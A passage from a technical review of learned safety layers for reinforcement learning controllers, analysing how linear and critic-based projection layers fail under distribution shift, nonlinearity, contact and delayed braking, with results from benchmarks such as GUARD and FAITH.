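Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, derive two bounds on the prediction error under such a shift. The first has the form

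expected squared error in use ≤ W × (a term that depends on the training data and the model),

where W is an upper bound on how much more common any state is in use than in training. If temperatures within half a degree of the limit made up 1% of the training data and make up 50% of the policy's experience, W is at least 50. If the training data contain no such temperatures, W is infinite and the bound is empty. The second bound limits the worst case:

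squared error ≤ (c + (L + L̂)ε)².

ε is the distance from the training data, L and L̂ limit how fast the true function and its estimate can change, and c is the error that remains at ε = 0. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as the policy moves away from the data.

Liu and colleagues keep the shift small by limiting how fast their simulated drone lands. It starts with slow landings. In each round, it flies the fastest landing that would still be safe under the estimated worst-case error, and they retrain the model on the result. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy has no such restriction. The function that Liu and colleagues learn also depends only on the state, because they assume that the effect of the motors is known. A projection layer would need bounds that cover combinations of state and action, and those bounds would still limit only the prediction error, not the error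 in the sensitivity.

### Policies that exploit model error

A policy may also settle on actions whose danger the model underestimates. Suppose the hall has 0.3 °C of headroom, and cutting either fan speed or water flow by one unit saves the same amount of electricity. The true sensitivity is (−0.3, −0.4), but the model has learned (−0.3, −0.1). The layer lets the policy cut fan speed by one unit, which uses up the 0.3 °C. It would also let the policy cut water flow by three units instead, for three times the saving. This raises the temperature by 1.2 °C and takes the hall 0.9 °C over its limit. Training for reward will favour the second option, even if the model is accurate for almost every other action.

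Researchers call this model exploitation, and most of their evidence concerns policies trained inside a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that such a pair is essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large.

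In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that policies exploit a model's errors mainly where data are scarce. In their example, an agent reaches its goal by passing through the walls of a maze, which its model wrongly permits. In their experiments on 10 × 10 mazes, models trained on 500 transitions predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly, and in the maze they plotted, the errors coincided with high epistemic uncertainty. They measured the models' accuracy but not how often a policy exploited the errors.

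*Dream-MPC* (2026), however, found only small differences between the returns its learned model predicted and those its agent obtained when swinging up a two-link pendulum, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step limited the exploitation of model errors. A projection layer predicts one step ahead and then measures the signal again, so it may share some of this protection.

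The closest evidence on safety comes from a second experiment by Seo and colleagues. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Their filter either accepted the proposed action or switched to a fallback policy, which they had trained inside the learned model to maximise predicted safety. Over 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter and 30% with it. The model overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, and the fallback policy proposed some of them. When the filter also treated high uncertainty, measured with an ensemble, as a failure, the robot failed 20% of the time. Overconfidence in unfamiliar actions probably caused a good part of the failures under the original filter.

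None of these studies tested a projection layer. A policy trained inside a model can earn reward for something impossible in reality, such as walking through a wall. Under a projection layer, the policy usually trains on the real machine or a full simulator, so training encourages an unsafe action only if that action earns real reward. Overheating the hall earns real reward because it saves electricity. In the tasks of Dalal and colleagues, a violation ended the episode and prevented further reward, so training discouraged unsafe actions even when the layer let them through.

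### Pretraining or continued training

Dalal and colleagues tried continuing to train the model as the policy changed, an obvious response to distribution shift, but saw no benefit over pretraining once. Their random-action episodes began at uniformly random positions in a small region, so the original data probably covered most of the states the policy reached later, leaving little room for improvement.

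In SafeRL-Kit, where the model trains alongside the policy, Zhang and colleagues added a warm-up for a fifth of training to avoid meaningless early corrections. Violations still occurred, which they attributed to errors in the linear approximation and the layer's one-step horizon. They did not compare this schedule with a pretrained layer, and their safety signal was a 0-or-1 flag rather than a smooth quantity like temperature, so the two studies don't show which schedule is better.

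Continued training supplies data from the states the policy currently visits, where *BlinkMimic* recommends that a model be accurate, but those data can lack variety. A policy that has nearly finished learning takes almost the same action whenever it returns to a similar state. The layer reduces the variation further, because after correction all the actions it changes at a given state satisfy ĝᵀa = d and so have the same component along ĝ. Such data cannot separate the sensitivity along ĝ from drift. The actions can still vary at right angles to ĝ, so the data may reveal that ĝ points in the wrong direction.

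Ju and colleagues add a term to the policy's loss that pulls its proposals towards the filtered actions. This term makes corrections fewer and smaller, but it is unlikely to restore the missing variety, because a policy that has learned to imitate the corrected actions will propose actions on the same boundary.

A model can also lose accuracy in states that the policy no longer visits. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a safety critic and a filter alongside the policy, keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions in its training data for this reason. Further training can also make a model less accurate. In an experiment by Bhamidipaty and colleagues on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, fine-tuning on uniformly chosen situations raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while concentrating on uncertain situations lowered it to 0.026. The fine-tuning used simulated human judgements of which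 predicted sequence looked more realistic, so the result may not apply to training on new measurements.

*Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) instead describes a controller that deliberately creates the missing variation. The controller tracks a backup direction, in which an input should restore safety, and the uncertainty in that input's effect. Before the uncertainty becomes dominant, the controller applies an input in the backup direction and adds the result to its data. This tests the response that an emergency correction would rely on, while such a correction is still possible.

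## What goes wrong when the constraint responds nonlinearly or late?

The sensitivity g(s) is the slope of the safety signal at zero action. If the slope changes as the action grows, even a linear model with exactly the right g makes errors. For example, doubling a fan's speed rarely doubles its cooling.

Let L limit how fast the slope can change, so that moving the action by a distance t changes the gradient of c(s, a) by at most Lt. The remainder adds up the change in slope on the way from zero to a:

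r(s, a) = ∫₀¹ [∇ₐc(s, ta) − ∇ₐc(s, 0)]ᵀa dt.

At the point ta, the term in brackets has length at most Lt‖a‖, so

|r(s, a)| ≤ ∫₀¹ Lt‖a‖² dt = ½L‖a‖².

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the layer executed (0.2, 0.8) and exceeded the limit by 0.4. If the signal also has curvature L = 0.5, the remainder can add up to ½ × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.17 to that excess. If the remainder equals its bound everywhere, r = ¼‖a‖², the excess is 0.57. Learning the exact sensitivity no longer removes all of it, because the corrected action (−0.04, 0.48) still exceeds the limit by 0.058.

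The sign of the curvature matters as well as its size. A signal that curves upwards lies above its tangent, so a linear model with the right slope underestimates the signal for every nonzero action, and every correction that leaves a nonzero action ends in a violation. With symmetric errors, about half of these corrections would. A signal that curves downwards makes the layer too cautious. More data will not help, because a linear model cannot represent curvature. If the data come from random actions spread symmetrically around zero, the best linear fit in this example still has the signal's slope at zero, and the curvature remains as prediction error.

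### Linearising at the proposal

If the model is nonlinear in the action, the layer can take its tangent at the proposal μ instead. The same derivation, started from μ, gives

|error| ≤ ½L‖a − μ‖².

The error now depends on the length of the correction, and an action that passes unchanged has no linearisation error. This reduces the error when the policy proposes large actions that need small corrections, but it can increase it in other cases. At the proposal (0.6, 0.8), the curved signal in the example rises by 1.25 and its slope is (1.3, 0.9). Projecting with this tangent gives the action (0.05, 0.42), which exceeds the limit by 0.11, almost twice as much as with the exact slope at zero. The correction is 0.66 long, while the action chosen with the slope at zero was 0.48 long.

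Taking a new tangent at the corrected action and correcting again reduces the excess to 0.002. Ju and colleagues use a single tangent and try to keep the corrections short, which is one reason they train the policy to imitate the filtered actions. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) linearises only a learned estimate of how much intervention an action will require later. It enforces its barrier condition exactly, so an inaccurate tangent can reduce performance but not safety. This requires a barrier function and a dynamics model that the designer already trusts.

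### Contacts and saturated actuators

Both bounds need a finite L, which does not exist for contact between solid objects. Suppose a robot hand is 0.3 cm from a box and moves a distance of a cm towards it. The box moves by max(0, a − 0.3) cm, so the sensitivity jumps from 0 to 1 when the hand touches it. A linear model taken at zero action has a slope of 0, so it predicts that the hand never moves the box, but a 1 cm movement pushes the box 0.7 cm, perhaps off the table.

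The tangent at a = 1 has the right slope for pushing, but it also predicts that a small enough action will pull the box back, which the hand cannot do. If the box is already 0.1 cm past its limit, the layer solves for an action that moves it back by 0.1 cm and gets a = 0.2. The hand then stops short of the box, which stays where it was.

The same mistake occurs on real tasks. In *Is Linear Feedback on Smoothed Dynamics Sufficient for Stabilizing Contact-Rich Plans?*, Shirai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) smoothed the contact model so that it had usable slopes everywhere, then tested linear controllers on two robot arms moving a cylinder, using more than 300 planned movements. The controllers generally performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to contact being one-sided and to the controllers' tendency to "push and pull" unless the smoothing was very slight.

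Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* that the usual precaution of trusting a linear model within some distance of the point where it was computed is inconsistent with one-sided contact. The model can be inaccurate for a short step away from an object but accurate for a longer step towards it. They add constraints that keep contact forces physically possible, such as a ban on pulling. Their method takes these constraints from a simulator that contains the objects' shapes, but a layer that learns its constraint from data has no such source.

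If the signal is continuous and its slope never exceeds some G, a much weaker bound still holds, and the remainder is at most 2G‖a‖. Halving the action then halves the bound instead of quartering it. If the safety signal is a velocity or an impact force, it can change almost instantly, and G may be too large for the bound to be useful.

Neural networks also have trouble learning such responses. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) trained 100 networks to predict the velocity of a falling mass as it hit soft ground, and another 100 for ground 25 times as stiff. The average squared error against the true response was about five times as large on the stiff ground. They attribute this partly to common training methods, which favour the smoothest function that fits the data and so blur sudden changes.

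In a further test with a simulated rolling cube, extra data closed the gap between training and test error for soft contact but not for stiff contact. Even the stiffest setting, comparable to the default of the widely used simulator MuJoCo, let a 10 cm cube sink 1.2 cm into the floor. Learned constraints that work in simulation may therefore be less accurate on real, harder objects. Dalal and colleagues used MuJoCo, but their tests do not show how stiff contact affects accuracy, because the spaceship's distance to a wall changed smoothly until it touched the wall, which ended the episode.

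Saturation produces a similar kink. Suppose each unit of water flow cools the hall by 0.4 °C, but the pump can deliver only one unit. If the hall needs 0.8 °C of cooling, a projection layer with a linear model will request two units, and the hall will cool by only 0.4 °C. A designer who knows the pump's maximum can add it to the projection as a bound on the action, but the model has to learn any limit the designer doesn't know, such as one in the heat exchanger. Beyond that limit the true slope is zero, so a tangent taken there gives the layer no direction for correcting the action.

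### When braking comes too late

A response can be perfectly linear in the action and still defeat a projection layer. Consider a spaceship at position x with velocity v, approaching a wall at x = 1. Each step lasts 0.1 time units, and the thrust a is between −1 and 1:

x′ = x + 0.1v + 0.005a, v′ = v + 0.1a.

At x = 0.95 and v = 1, the next position is 1.05 + 0.005a. Full reverse thrust gives 1.045 and full forward thrust gives 1.055, so every action leads to a position past the wall.

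Now fit the model of Dalal and colleagues, which has no drift term, to data with independent actions that average zero. At any given velocity, the least-squares estimate is

ĝ = 0.005 + 0.1v × E[a] / E[a²] = 0.005.

This is exactly the true sensitivity. The model predicts a next position of 0.95 + 0.005a, which is at most 0.955, so the layer lets every action through. The whole error is the missing drift of 0.1, which is twenty times the largest effect the thrust can have in one step.

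Adding a drift term makes the one-step prediction exact, but the ship still crosses the wall. The projection now requires 0.1 + 0.005a ≤ 0.05, or a ≤ −10, and the engine can deliver only −1. A ship with velocity 1 needs ten steps of full reverse thrust to stop and travels ½v² = 0.5 in that time, so it had to start braking by x = 0.5. At this speed, the layer does not reject any action until about x = 0.9, so it approves every action between 0.5 and 0.9 even though a crash is already unavoidable.

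In control theory, recursive feasibility means that each safe action leaves another safe action available at the next step. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) points out that one-step safety does not guarantee this, even without disturbances.

One way to add foresight is to include the stopping distance in a barrier function. For a ship moving towards the wall, take h = 1 − x − ½v². Substituting the equations of motion gives

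h(s′) = h(s) − (1 + a)(0.1v + 0.005a).

Full reverse thrust keeps h constant, so if h starts non-negative, a safe action is always available. At v = 1 and zero thrust, h changes over one step at a rate of 0.105 per unit of action, compared with 0.005 for position. Braking therefore has an immediate effect on the quantity that the layer constrains, instead of a delayed one.

The barrier depends on an accurate model of the ship's brakes. If the real engine delivers only 80% of the assumed reverse thrust, the stopping distance is 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the layer will let the ship enter states from which it cannot recover. *FAITH* tests a more serious version of this error. A simulated mass had to stay within one unit of the centre, although it earned the most reward two units away. One barrier layer ignored the limit on acceleration and treated the velocity as if the controller could set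 it directly. It kept the mass safe in 99.95% of runs with a cautious barrier gain of 0.5, but in none with a gain of 3. Following the edge of such a barrier requires a deceleration equal to the gain times the speed. At speed 1, that is 0.5 with the lower gain and 3 with the higher one, but the engine could deliver only 1.

Dalal and colleagues left out the drift term and still recorded no violations with their spaceships. They started corrections 0.05 short of each wall to allow for inertia. In the units of the example, a driftless layer with this gap can stop a ship travelling at up to about 0.23, so the gap can make up for the missing term if the ships approach walls slowly enough.

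### Gradient steps on a cost critic

When nobody can write down a stopping distance, a cost critic can supply the foresight and represent curvature as well. The Unrolling Safety Layer of Zhang and colleagues rejects an action if its predicted discounted cost Q_c is above 0.1. Each violation costs 1 and each step of delay multiplies the cost by 0.99, so with an accurate critic a certain violation counts against an action up to 229 steps in advance. Each of its gradient steps, up to 20 per decision, has the form

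a ← a − 0.05 × ∇ₐQ_c / (largest component of ∇ₐQ_c, in absolute value).

The layer can follow a curved constraint because it recalculates the slope at each point. In the two-dimensional example, the same procedure with an exact model of the curved signal moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.05, 0.35) in 13 iterations. The signal rises by 0.156, which is within the headroom of 0.2, so the curvature error is gone.

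The procedure loses this advantage if the critic is wrong, because an error in the critic's estimate shifts the threshold. *SGPC* (2026) notes this effect in a method that uses a cost critic to guide a policy during training. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, a limit of 0.1 effectively becomes 0.15, and the layer may approve an action with a 15% chance of causing an immediate violation.

The critic can also predict values accurately but get the slope wrong, as in the earlier example of a rippling error. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) measured this on a simulated pendulum, with a critic for reward instead of cost. They fixed a random policy, trained a critic on values in the usual way, and compared its slope with the true slope, which they computed by differentiating through the simulator. They report that this critic "completely fails" to predict the true slope,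 while a critic trained to match slopes became progressively more accurate.

This was one small task with four training runs, and D'Oro and Jaśkowski remark that conventional methods still learn reasonable policies from such critics. That is less reassuring for a projection layer, because it executes the result of each correction immediately, whereas a policy can average out bad slopes over thousands of updates. Training on slopes also needs a differentiable model of the dynamics and roughly doubles the training time. When D'Oro and Jaśkowski trained on slopes alone, the critic tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the value error in the loss too.

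Dividing the critic's gradient by its largest component makes a bad slope more harmful, because that component then moves by exactly 0.05 per iteration even when the gradient is so small that it is mostly noise. Twenty iterations can therefore move a component by up to 1 in a meaningless direction. The limit on total movement does prevent the very large corrections that the closed-form solution produces when the estimated sensitivity is close to zero.

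Even with a perfect critic, the search can end at an unsafe action when a safe one exists. Suppose a car faces two obstacles. The predicted cost is 0.5 for steering straight ahead, 0.3 for steering into the gap between the obstacles on the left, and 0.05 for steering around both on the right. If the proposal is slightly to the left, every step leads further into the gap, where the slope falls to zero. The layer stops there after 20 iterations and executes an action that the critic predicts is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the iterations may not converge even to a local optimum. They expect good results when the proposal is already close to a safe action, so they also penalize predicted cost when training the policy.

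Their results depend heavily on that penalty. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running but must stay below a speed limit. The table gives the share of time steps on which it broke the limit after training.

| Method | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No safety method | 95.34% |
| Gradient steps only | 38.87% |
| Linear projection layer | 12.73% |
| Penalty only | 5.05% |
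| Penalty and gradient steps | 0.63% |

The full method was far safer than the linear layer, both here and on four other tasks, where its violation rates were 0% to 0.85%, compared with 2.6% to 18.8% for the linear layer. But the linear layer did not have the penalty, so it is fairer to compare it with the gradient steps alone. On the speed-limit task, these steps did worse than the linear layer, despite the nonlinear critic and the longer horizon. A running robot proposes actions far from any safe one, so the steps had to change them a lot.

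When a drone had to follow a circular path, the gradient steps alone reduced violations to 0.62%. The linear layer's rate was 18.79%, but this was measured in separate runs where the unprotected policy also violated the constraint twice as often. The linear layer was also at a disadvantage in all these tasks because the safety signal was either 0 or 1, which no linear function of the action fits well. The evidence therefore favours combining a nonlinear layer with a trained policy, but it doesn't show that replacing the linear model is enough by itself. Each decision took 2.5 milliseconds with the gradient steps and 0.8 with the linear layer.

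### Training a network to do the projection

*FAITH*, from October 2026, avoids the search at decision time. It first changes what the critic predicts. The critic of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the current policy will choose all later actions, so it may reject an action only because that policy would forget to brake afterwards. The new critic, Q, instead predicts the worst harm that will occur if every later action is as safe as possible. Harm is the amount by which the signal exceeds its limit, or the headroom with its sign reversed:

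Q(s, a) = max{−d(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

If the spaceship is at x = 0.4 with v = 1, full braking stops it at 0.9, so Q = −0.1. After one step of full forward thrust, it can stop no earlier than 1.11, so Q = 0.11. A perfect critic therefore rejects that action, even though the ship starts more than half a unit from the wall.

An auxiliary network, the backup actor, learns which a′ gives the minimum. The layer accepts an action if the learned estimate satisfies Q̂(s, a) + m ≤ 0, where m is a margin. A third network receives the state and the proposal and outputs the executed action directly. Its training minimises

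‖a* − μ‖² + β max{0, Q̂(s, a*) + m},

which penalises both the size of the correction and any failure to reach the accepted set. If no action is acceptable, the same loss leads the network towards the action with the least predicted harm, whereas an ordinary projection has no solution. The task policy trains on reward alone, with the filter in place.

The weight β has to be large. Suppose each unit of correction lowers Q̂ by q. After a correction of length D, going further adds 2D per unit to the first term and removes βq per unit from the second, so the network stops short of the accepted set if βq is less than 2D. For the spaceship at v = 1, q is about 0.1, and changing full forward thrust to full reverse requires D = 2, so β must be at least 40. In the test with the simulated mass, the full weight gave 100% safety from all starting points where safety was possible, and a quarter of that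 weight gave 0.01%.

The other results are strong. On the same task, the method achieved a return of −220.6, close to the −219.4 of an optimal controller calculated from the equations of motion. On a simulated car that had to circle within boundaries, it had no violations. On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas, it raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. The best barrier layer that was equally safe kept 90%.

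When strong pushes unbalanced the robot, the method stayed safe in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52% for the best barrier layer and 21.53% without a filter. It stayed safe partly by letting the robot fall away from the protected area, which considerably reduced the return. Nobody knows how many of the remaining failures were avoidable. The tests on a physical humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

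For an executed action a*, the true worst harm is the sum of three terms:

Q(s, a*) = [Q(s, a*) − Q̂(s, a*)] + [Q̂(s, a*) + m] − m.

The first bracket is the critic's error. The second is the projection network's shortfall, which is positive when the network's output falls outside the accepted set. A violation is unavoidable when their sum exceeds the margin. There is no curvature term because the layer never replaces the critic with a linear approximation. However, the network adds an error that an exact projection doesn't have.

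An ablation in *FAITH* suggests that the critic's error can be the more important of the two. The ablation kept the critic and the policy but replaced the projection network with a search over 1,025 random actions, which executed the accepted action closest to the proposal. The search has no shortfall whenever it finds an accepted action, but it was less safe on the car task, at 96.88% against the network's 100%, and 18 times slower. One possible reason is that the closest accepted action lies near the edge of the accepted set, where a small critic error is enough to cause a violation, while the network may have overcorrected. Another is that the policy had learned to work with the network's corrections and met unfamiliar states under the search. *FAITH* does not test either explanation.

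The critic's accuracy also depended heavily on its training data. During training, the method sometimes gives the backup actor control of the machine, so that the data include the results of the actions the critic's predictions assume. Without this data, average safety fell from 100% to 83.87% on the simulated mass, with large differences between training runs, and to 97.66% on the car.

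## How often do learned safety layers fail in experiments?

Dalal and colleagues, who introduced the linear layer, ran ten training runs with it on each of two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, and none of the 40 runs recorded a violation. Without the layer, many episodes ended at a wall. They also tried penalising the policy for coming near the walls, using penalty zones of six widths, but at every width a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, only the policies trained with the layer learned to reach the target.

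These tasks suit a linear model unusually well. In the ball tasks, the action sets the ball's velocity, so the next position is close to the current position plus a constant times the action. The safety signal is the distance to a wall, which changes smoothly and gives warning long before contact. The layer also had room for error because its limits lay inside the walls, by 0.1 in the ball tasks and 0.05 in the spaceship tasks, in spaces about 1 wide.

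The ball's target also always appeared at least 0.2 from every wall, which is 0.1 inside the layer's own limit, so a well-trained policy would rarely need correcting. A harder test would be a policy that gets more reward by staying close to the limit, like the one that saves electricity by keeping the server hall warm.

### Nine robots and eight hazards

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested the same layer on nine simulated robots. In the main task, each robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazards. A robot can drive or walk through a hazard, but this adds to its cost. Every method builds on the same reinforcement learning algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which ignores the cost when used alone.

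The table shows the average total cost and reward per episode at the end of training. The nonlinear layer is the Unrolling Safety Layer, which corrects actions by taking gradient steps on a cost critic.

| Robot (action components) | Cost: TRPO alone | Cost: linear layer | Cost: nonlinear layer | Reward: TRPO alone | Reward: linear layer | Reward: nonlinear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (2) | 7.46 | 3.52 | 7.00 | 26.2 | 19.1 | 24.7 |
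| Swimmer (2) | 11.41 | 4.45 | 10.24 | 31.5 | 9.2 | 30.3 |
| Arm3 (3) | 23.86 | 0.48 | 8.68 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Drone (4) | 1.68 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| Hopper (5) | 7.35 | 8.94 | 8.15 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 32.6 |
| Arm6 (6) | 15.01 | 14.18 | 9.45 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Humanoid (6) | 8.23 | 10.15 | 9.30 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Ant (8) | 7.97 | 45.98 | 9.22 | 59.4 | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Walker (10) | 9.81 | 12.74 | 9.95 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

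The linear layer more than halved the cost for Point, Swimmer, Arm3 and Drone. It barely changed the cost for Arm6, and it increased the cost for all four legged robots. Ant, which has four legs, had almost six times the cost it had without protection.

The reward fell for every robot, by between 20% and 79%, so some of the improvement in safety may come from robots moving less. Swimmer's cost fell by 61% but its reward fell by 71%, so it incurred more cost per unit of reward than before. Moving less can't fully explain the result for Arm3, whose cost fell by 98% and its reward by 79%.

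Zhao and colleagues also had the robots push a ball, chase moving targets and defend an area, and they repeated the main task with hazards that slowly follow the robot. Across the 45 combinations of robot and task, the linear layer lowered the final cost in 30 and raised it in 15. Twelve of the 15 increases involved robots with legs. The final cost reached zero only once, when the drone defended an area. The layer did best on defence, where the cost fell for all nine robots, but so did the reward. The Point robot's reward fell from 71.8 to −89.9.

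TRPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method, did better than the linear layer on the main task. It adds a cost penalty to the training objective and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. It lowered the cost for all nine robots and had a lower cost than the linear layer for all but Arm3 and Drone.

These figures are total costs, so they don't say how often the layer let an unsafe action through.

### The same layer on a simple robot

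Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the linear layer only on the Point robot and added it to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another standard algorithm. The robot had to reach a goal or push a box to one, with one or four obstacles in the way. These were either hazards, which the robot can enter, or solid pillars. The table shows the results with the layer as a multiple of those for PPO alone, averaged over five training runs.

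| Task | Obstacles | Obstacle size | Episode cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal | 1 hazard | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Reach goal | 4 hazards | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Reach goal | 1 hazard | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Reach goal | 4 hazards | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Reach goal | 1 pillar | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Reach goal | 4 pillars | 0.15 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Push box | 1 hazard | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
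| Push box | 4 hazards | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.91 |

On average, the layer reduced the episode cost by about 5%. In five of the eight tasks, the average cost over all of training was higher with the layer than without it. The study gives identical cost figures for the task with four large hazards and the task with one pillar, which may be a copying error, but leaving out either task would not change the overall result. The reward hardly changed in most tasks, so the layer probably had little effect on what the robot did.

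The study's proposed filter had no constraint violations in any of the eight tasks. It tries out actions in the simulator instead of learning a model, and restores the original state after each trial. Its safety signal also includes how fast the robot is approaching an obstacle.

### Is the linear model to blame?

Both studies attribute the failures to the linear approximation. *GUARD* attributes Ant's high cost to the robot's strongly nonlinear dynamics. The 2024 study makes the same argument about its simulator, MuJoCo, but gives more weight to the possibility that no safe action exists. Neither study reports its learned model's error in predicting the cost or estimating the sensitivity, so the explanation is inferred from the outcomes, some of which don't fit it.

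If nonlinear dynamics were the main cause, the layer should work about equally well whenever it controls the same robot. In GUARD, it changed Point's cost by very different amounts:

- −92% when defending an area
- −53% when reaching goals among fixed hazards
- −9% when pushing a ball
- +58% when chasing targets.

The robot responds to its motors in the same way in all four tasks, but it visits different states, where the model may be more or less accurate. That would be as much a problem with the data as with linearity. Dalal and colleagues also used MuJoCo, so the simulator alone cannot be the cause.

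The nonlinear layer provides another test because its critic can represent curvature. It reduced Ant's cost from 46.0 with the linear layer to 9.2, which suggests that something about the linear layer did real harm, but the cost was still higher than the 8.0 with no layer. In the main task, the nonlinear layer failed to reduce the cost for the same four legged robots as the linear one. When the hazards followed the robot, it reduced the cost for three of the four, but by no more than 14%. Curvature may explain some of the damage, but it doesn't explain why neither layer gave these robots much protection.

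Even this comparison changes several things at once, because the nonlinear layer also predicts costs many steps ahead, limits the size of its corrections and keeps training its critic. The Ant agent earned almost the same reward with this layer as with no layer, so the layer may have avoided harm mainly by making few effective corrections.

Zhao and colleagues give some support to the linearisation argument in a small separate experiment. They simulated a robot steering past one obstacle, using exact dynamics instead of a learned model. One version of their filter evaluated each action over 0.00001 seconds, effectively using the instantaneous rate of change, but the robot applied each action for 0.01 seconds. Between steps 50 and 60, the safety measure jumped far past its limit. When the filter evaluated each action over the full 0.01 seconds, the measure fell steadily to a safe value. At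 least in this setting, a local approximation can cause a violation even without model error.

### A cost that gives no warning

The choice of safety signal may matter more than the shape of the model. In the 2024 study, the cost of a hazard is

c = max(0, R − distance to the centre of the closest hazard),

where R is the hazard's radius. The cost is therefore zero everywhere outside the hazards, whether the robot is far away or about to enter one. For pillars, it is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, use the same definitions in experiments built on the *GUARD* benchmark, so they probably apply to the *GUARD* results as well.

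*GUARD* sets the target cost to zero. If the layer uses this as its limit, the robot has no headroom anywhere outside a hazard, and the correction becomes

λĝ = (ĝᵀμ / ‖ĝ‖²) ĝ, whenever ĝᵀμ is positive.

This projection removes any part of the proposed action that points along ĝ, however small ĝ is. In open space, the true sensitivity is zero, so ĝ is only training noise. Suppose the policy proposes (0.6, 0.8). If ĝ = (0.001, 0), the layer executes (0, 0.8), so an error of 0.001 removes all movement in the first component. With ĝ = (−0.001, 0) instead, the layer changes nothing.

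Needless corrections of this kind could explain why all nine robots lost reward in the main task. The 2024 study lists no cost limit for its linear layer. If the limit was even slightly positive, such small errors would not have triggered a correction, which would fit the almost unchanged reward in that study.

Inside a hazard, by contrast, there may be no available action that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the robot is 0.1 inside the edge and a full-strength action changes its next position by 0.005, as in the earlier spaceship example. Leaving the hazard in one step would take 20 times the strongest possible action. The formula still returns an action, and the motors apply as much of it as they can.

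For a robot on wheels, full power away from the centre is a reasonable response. For Ant, it could mean extreme torques at several of its eight joints. The robot might then fall over and stay in the hazard, adding to its cost at every step. This would fit a high cost and a reward less than half as large, but *GUARD* does not describe how Ant moved, so this is a guess.

To check for safe actions, Zhao and colleagues used the simulator to compute the effect of actions across the robot's whole range in one randomly chosen unsafe state. When the signal depended only on distance, no action improved it. When they added the speed of approach to the signal, some actions improved it, and the number of such actions grew with the weight given to speed. A perfect model of the distance signal would therefore not have helped in that state. One state can't show how common the problem is, but it is unlikely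 to be rare because position responds slowly to force in most of these robots.

Dalal and colleagues largely avoided both difficulties because their distance signal is informative everywhere and their layer starts correcting actions before the object reaches the true boundary.

### Training data, crowding and chance

*GUARD* collects its pretraining data during the first third of training, when TRPO runs without any constraint. This gives about 2 million steps for most robots and 10 million for Ant and Walker, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the problem. But the data may lack variety, because a partly trained policy takes similar actions in similar states. It is also harder to vary actions in every direction with Ant's eight action components than with Point's two. Like nonlinear dynamics, a lack of variety could therefore produce the worst results for the most complex robots.

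The closed-form projection also assumes that only one constraint is active at a time, while *GUARD* places eight hazards around the robot. As a rough check, the layer in the 2024 study reduced the cost by an average of 11% with one obstacle and not at all with four. Crowding may worsen the layer's performance, but it can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the layer achieves so little even with one obstacle.

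Some of the differences may be due to chance. *GUARD* averages only two training runs for each result and gives no measure of their spread. The cost increases of 22% to 30% for Hopper, Humanoid and Walker in the main task could easily reflect two unlucky runs. Hopper and Humanoid also had lower costs with the layer in the other three tasks with fixed hazards. Ant's result is harder to attribute to chance, because its cost rose in four of the five settings, by factors of 2.8 to 5.8.

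### How to separate the causes

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question. *GUARD* and the 2024 study describe the field as it was when they were published, and newer work often compares other methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, tests its method against ten constrained reinforcement learning algorithms with a cost target of zero, and none of the ten is a safety layer. Projection still appears in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), an autonomous driving study whose baselines include the Unrolling Safety Layer and QPSL, which is apparently a layer based on quadratic programming.

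Other recent work changes the layer itself. *CALOS* (2026) trains simulated quadrotors with a layer based on a control-affine model. In a test with the layer switched off, the mean sideways error was 55–74% lower than for PPO trained without a layer. This tells us about what the policy learned, but not how often the layer approves an unsafe action. *FAITH*, the October 2026 method with very few violations, replaced both the safety signal and the linear model, so its success doesn't show which of the two had caused the earlier failures.

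A better experiment would change the layer from *GUARD* one part at a time, with at least ten training runs for each version.

| Change | Likely cause if the cost falls |
|---|---|
| Use the true sensitivity, measured in the simulator | Error in the learned sensitivity |
| Use the simulator's full response instead of a linear model | Curvature, if the true sensitivity alone did not help |
| Add approach speed to the safety signal | Too little warning, or no safe action |
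| Pretrain on a new random action at every step | Too little variety in the policy's data |
| Use one hazard instead of eight | Several constraints active at once |

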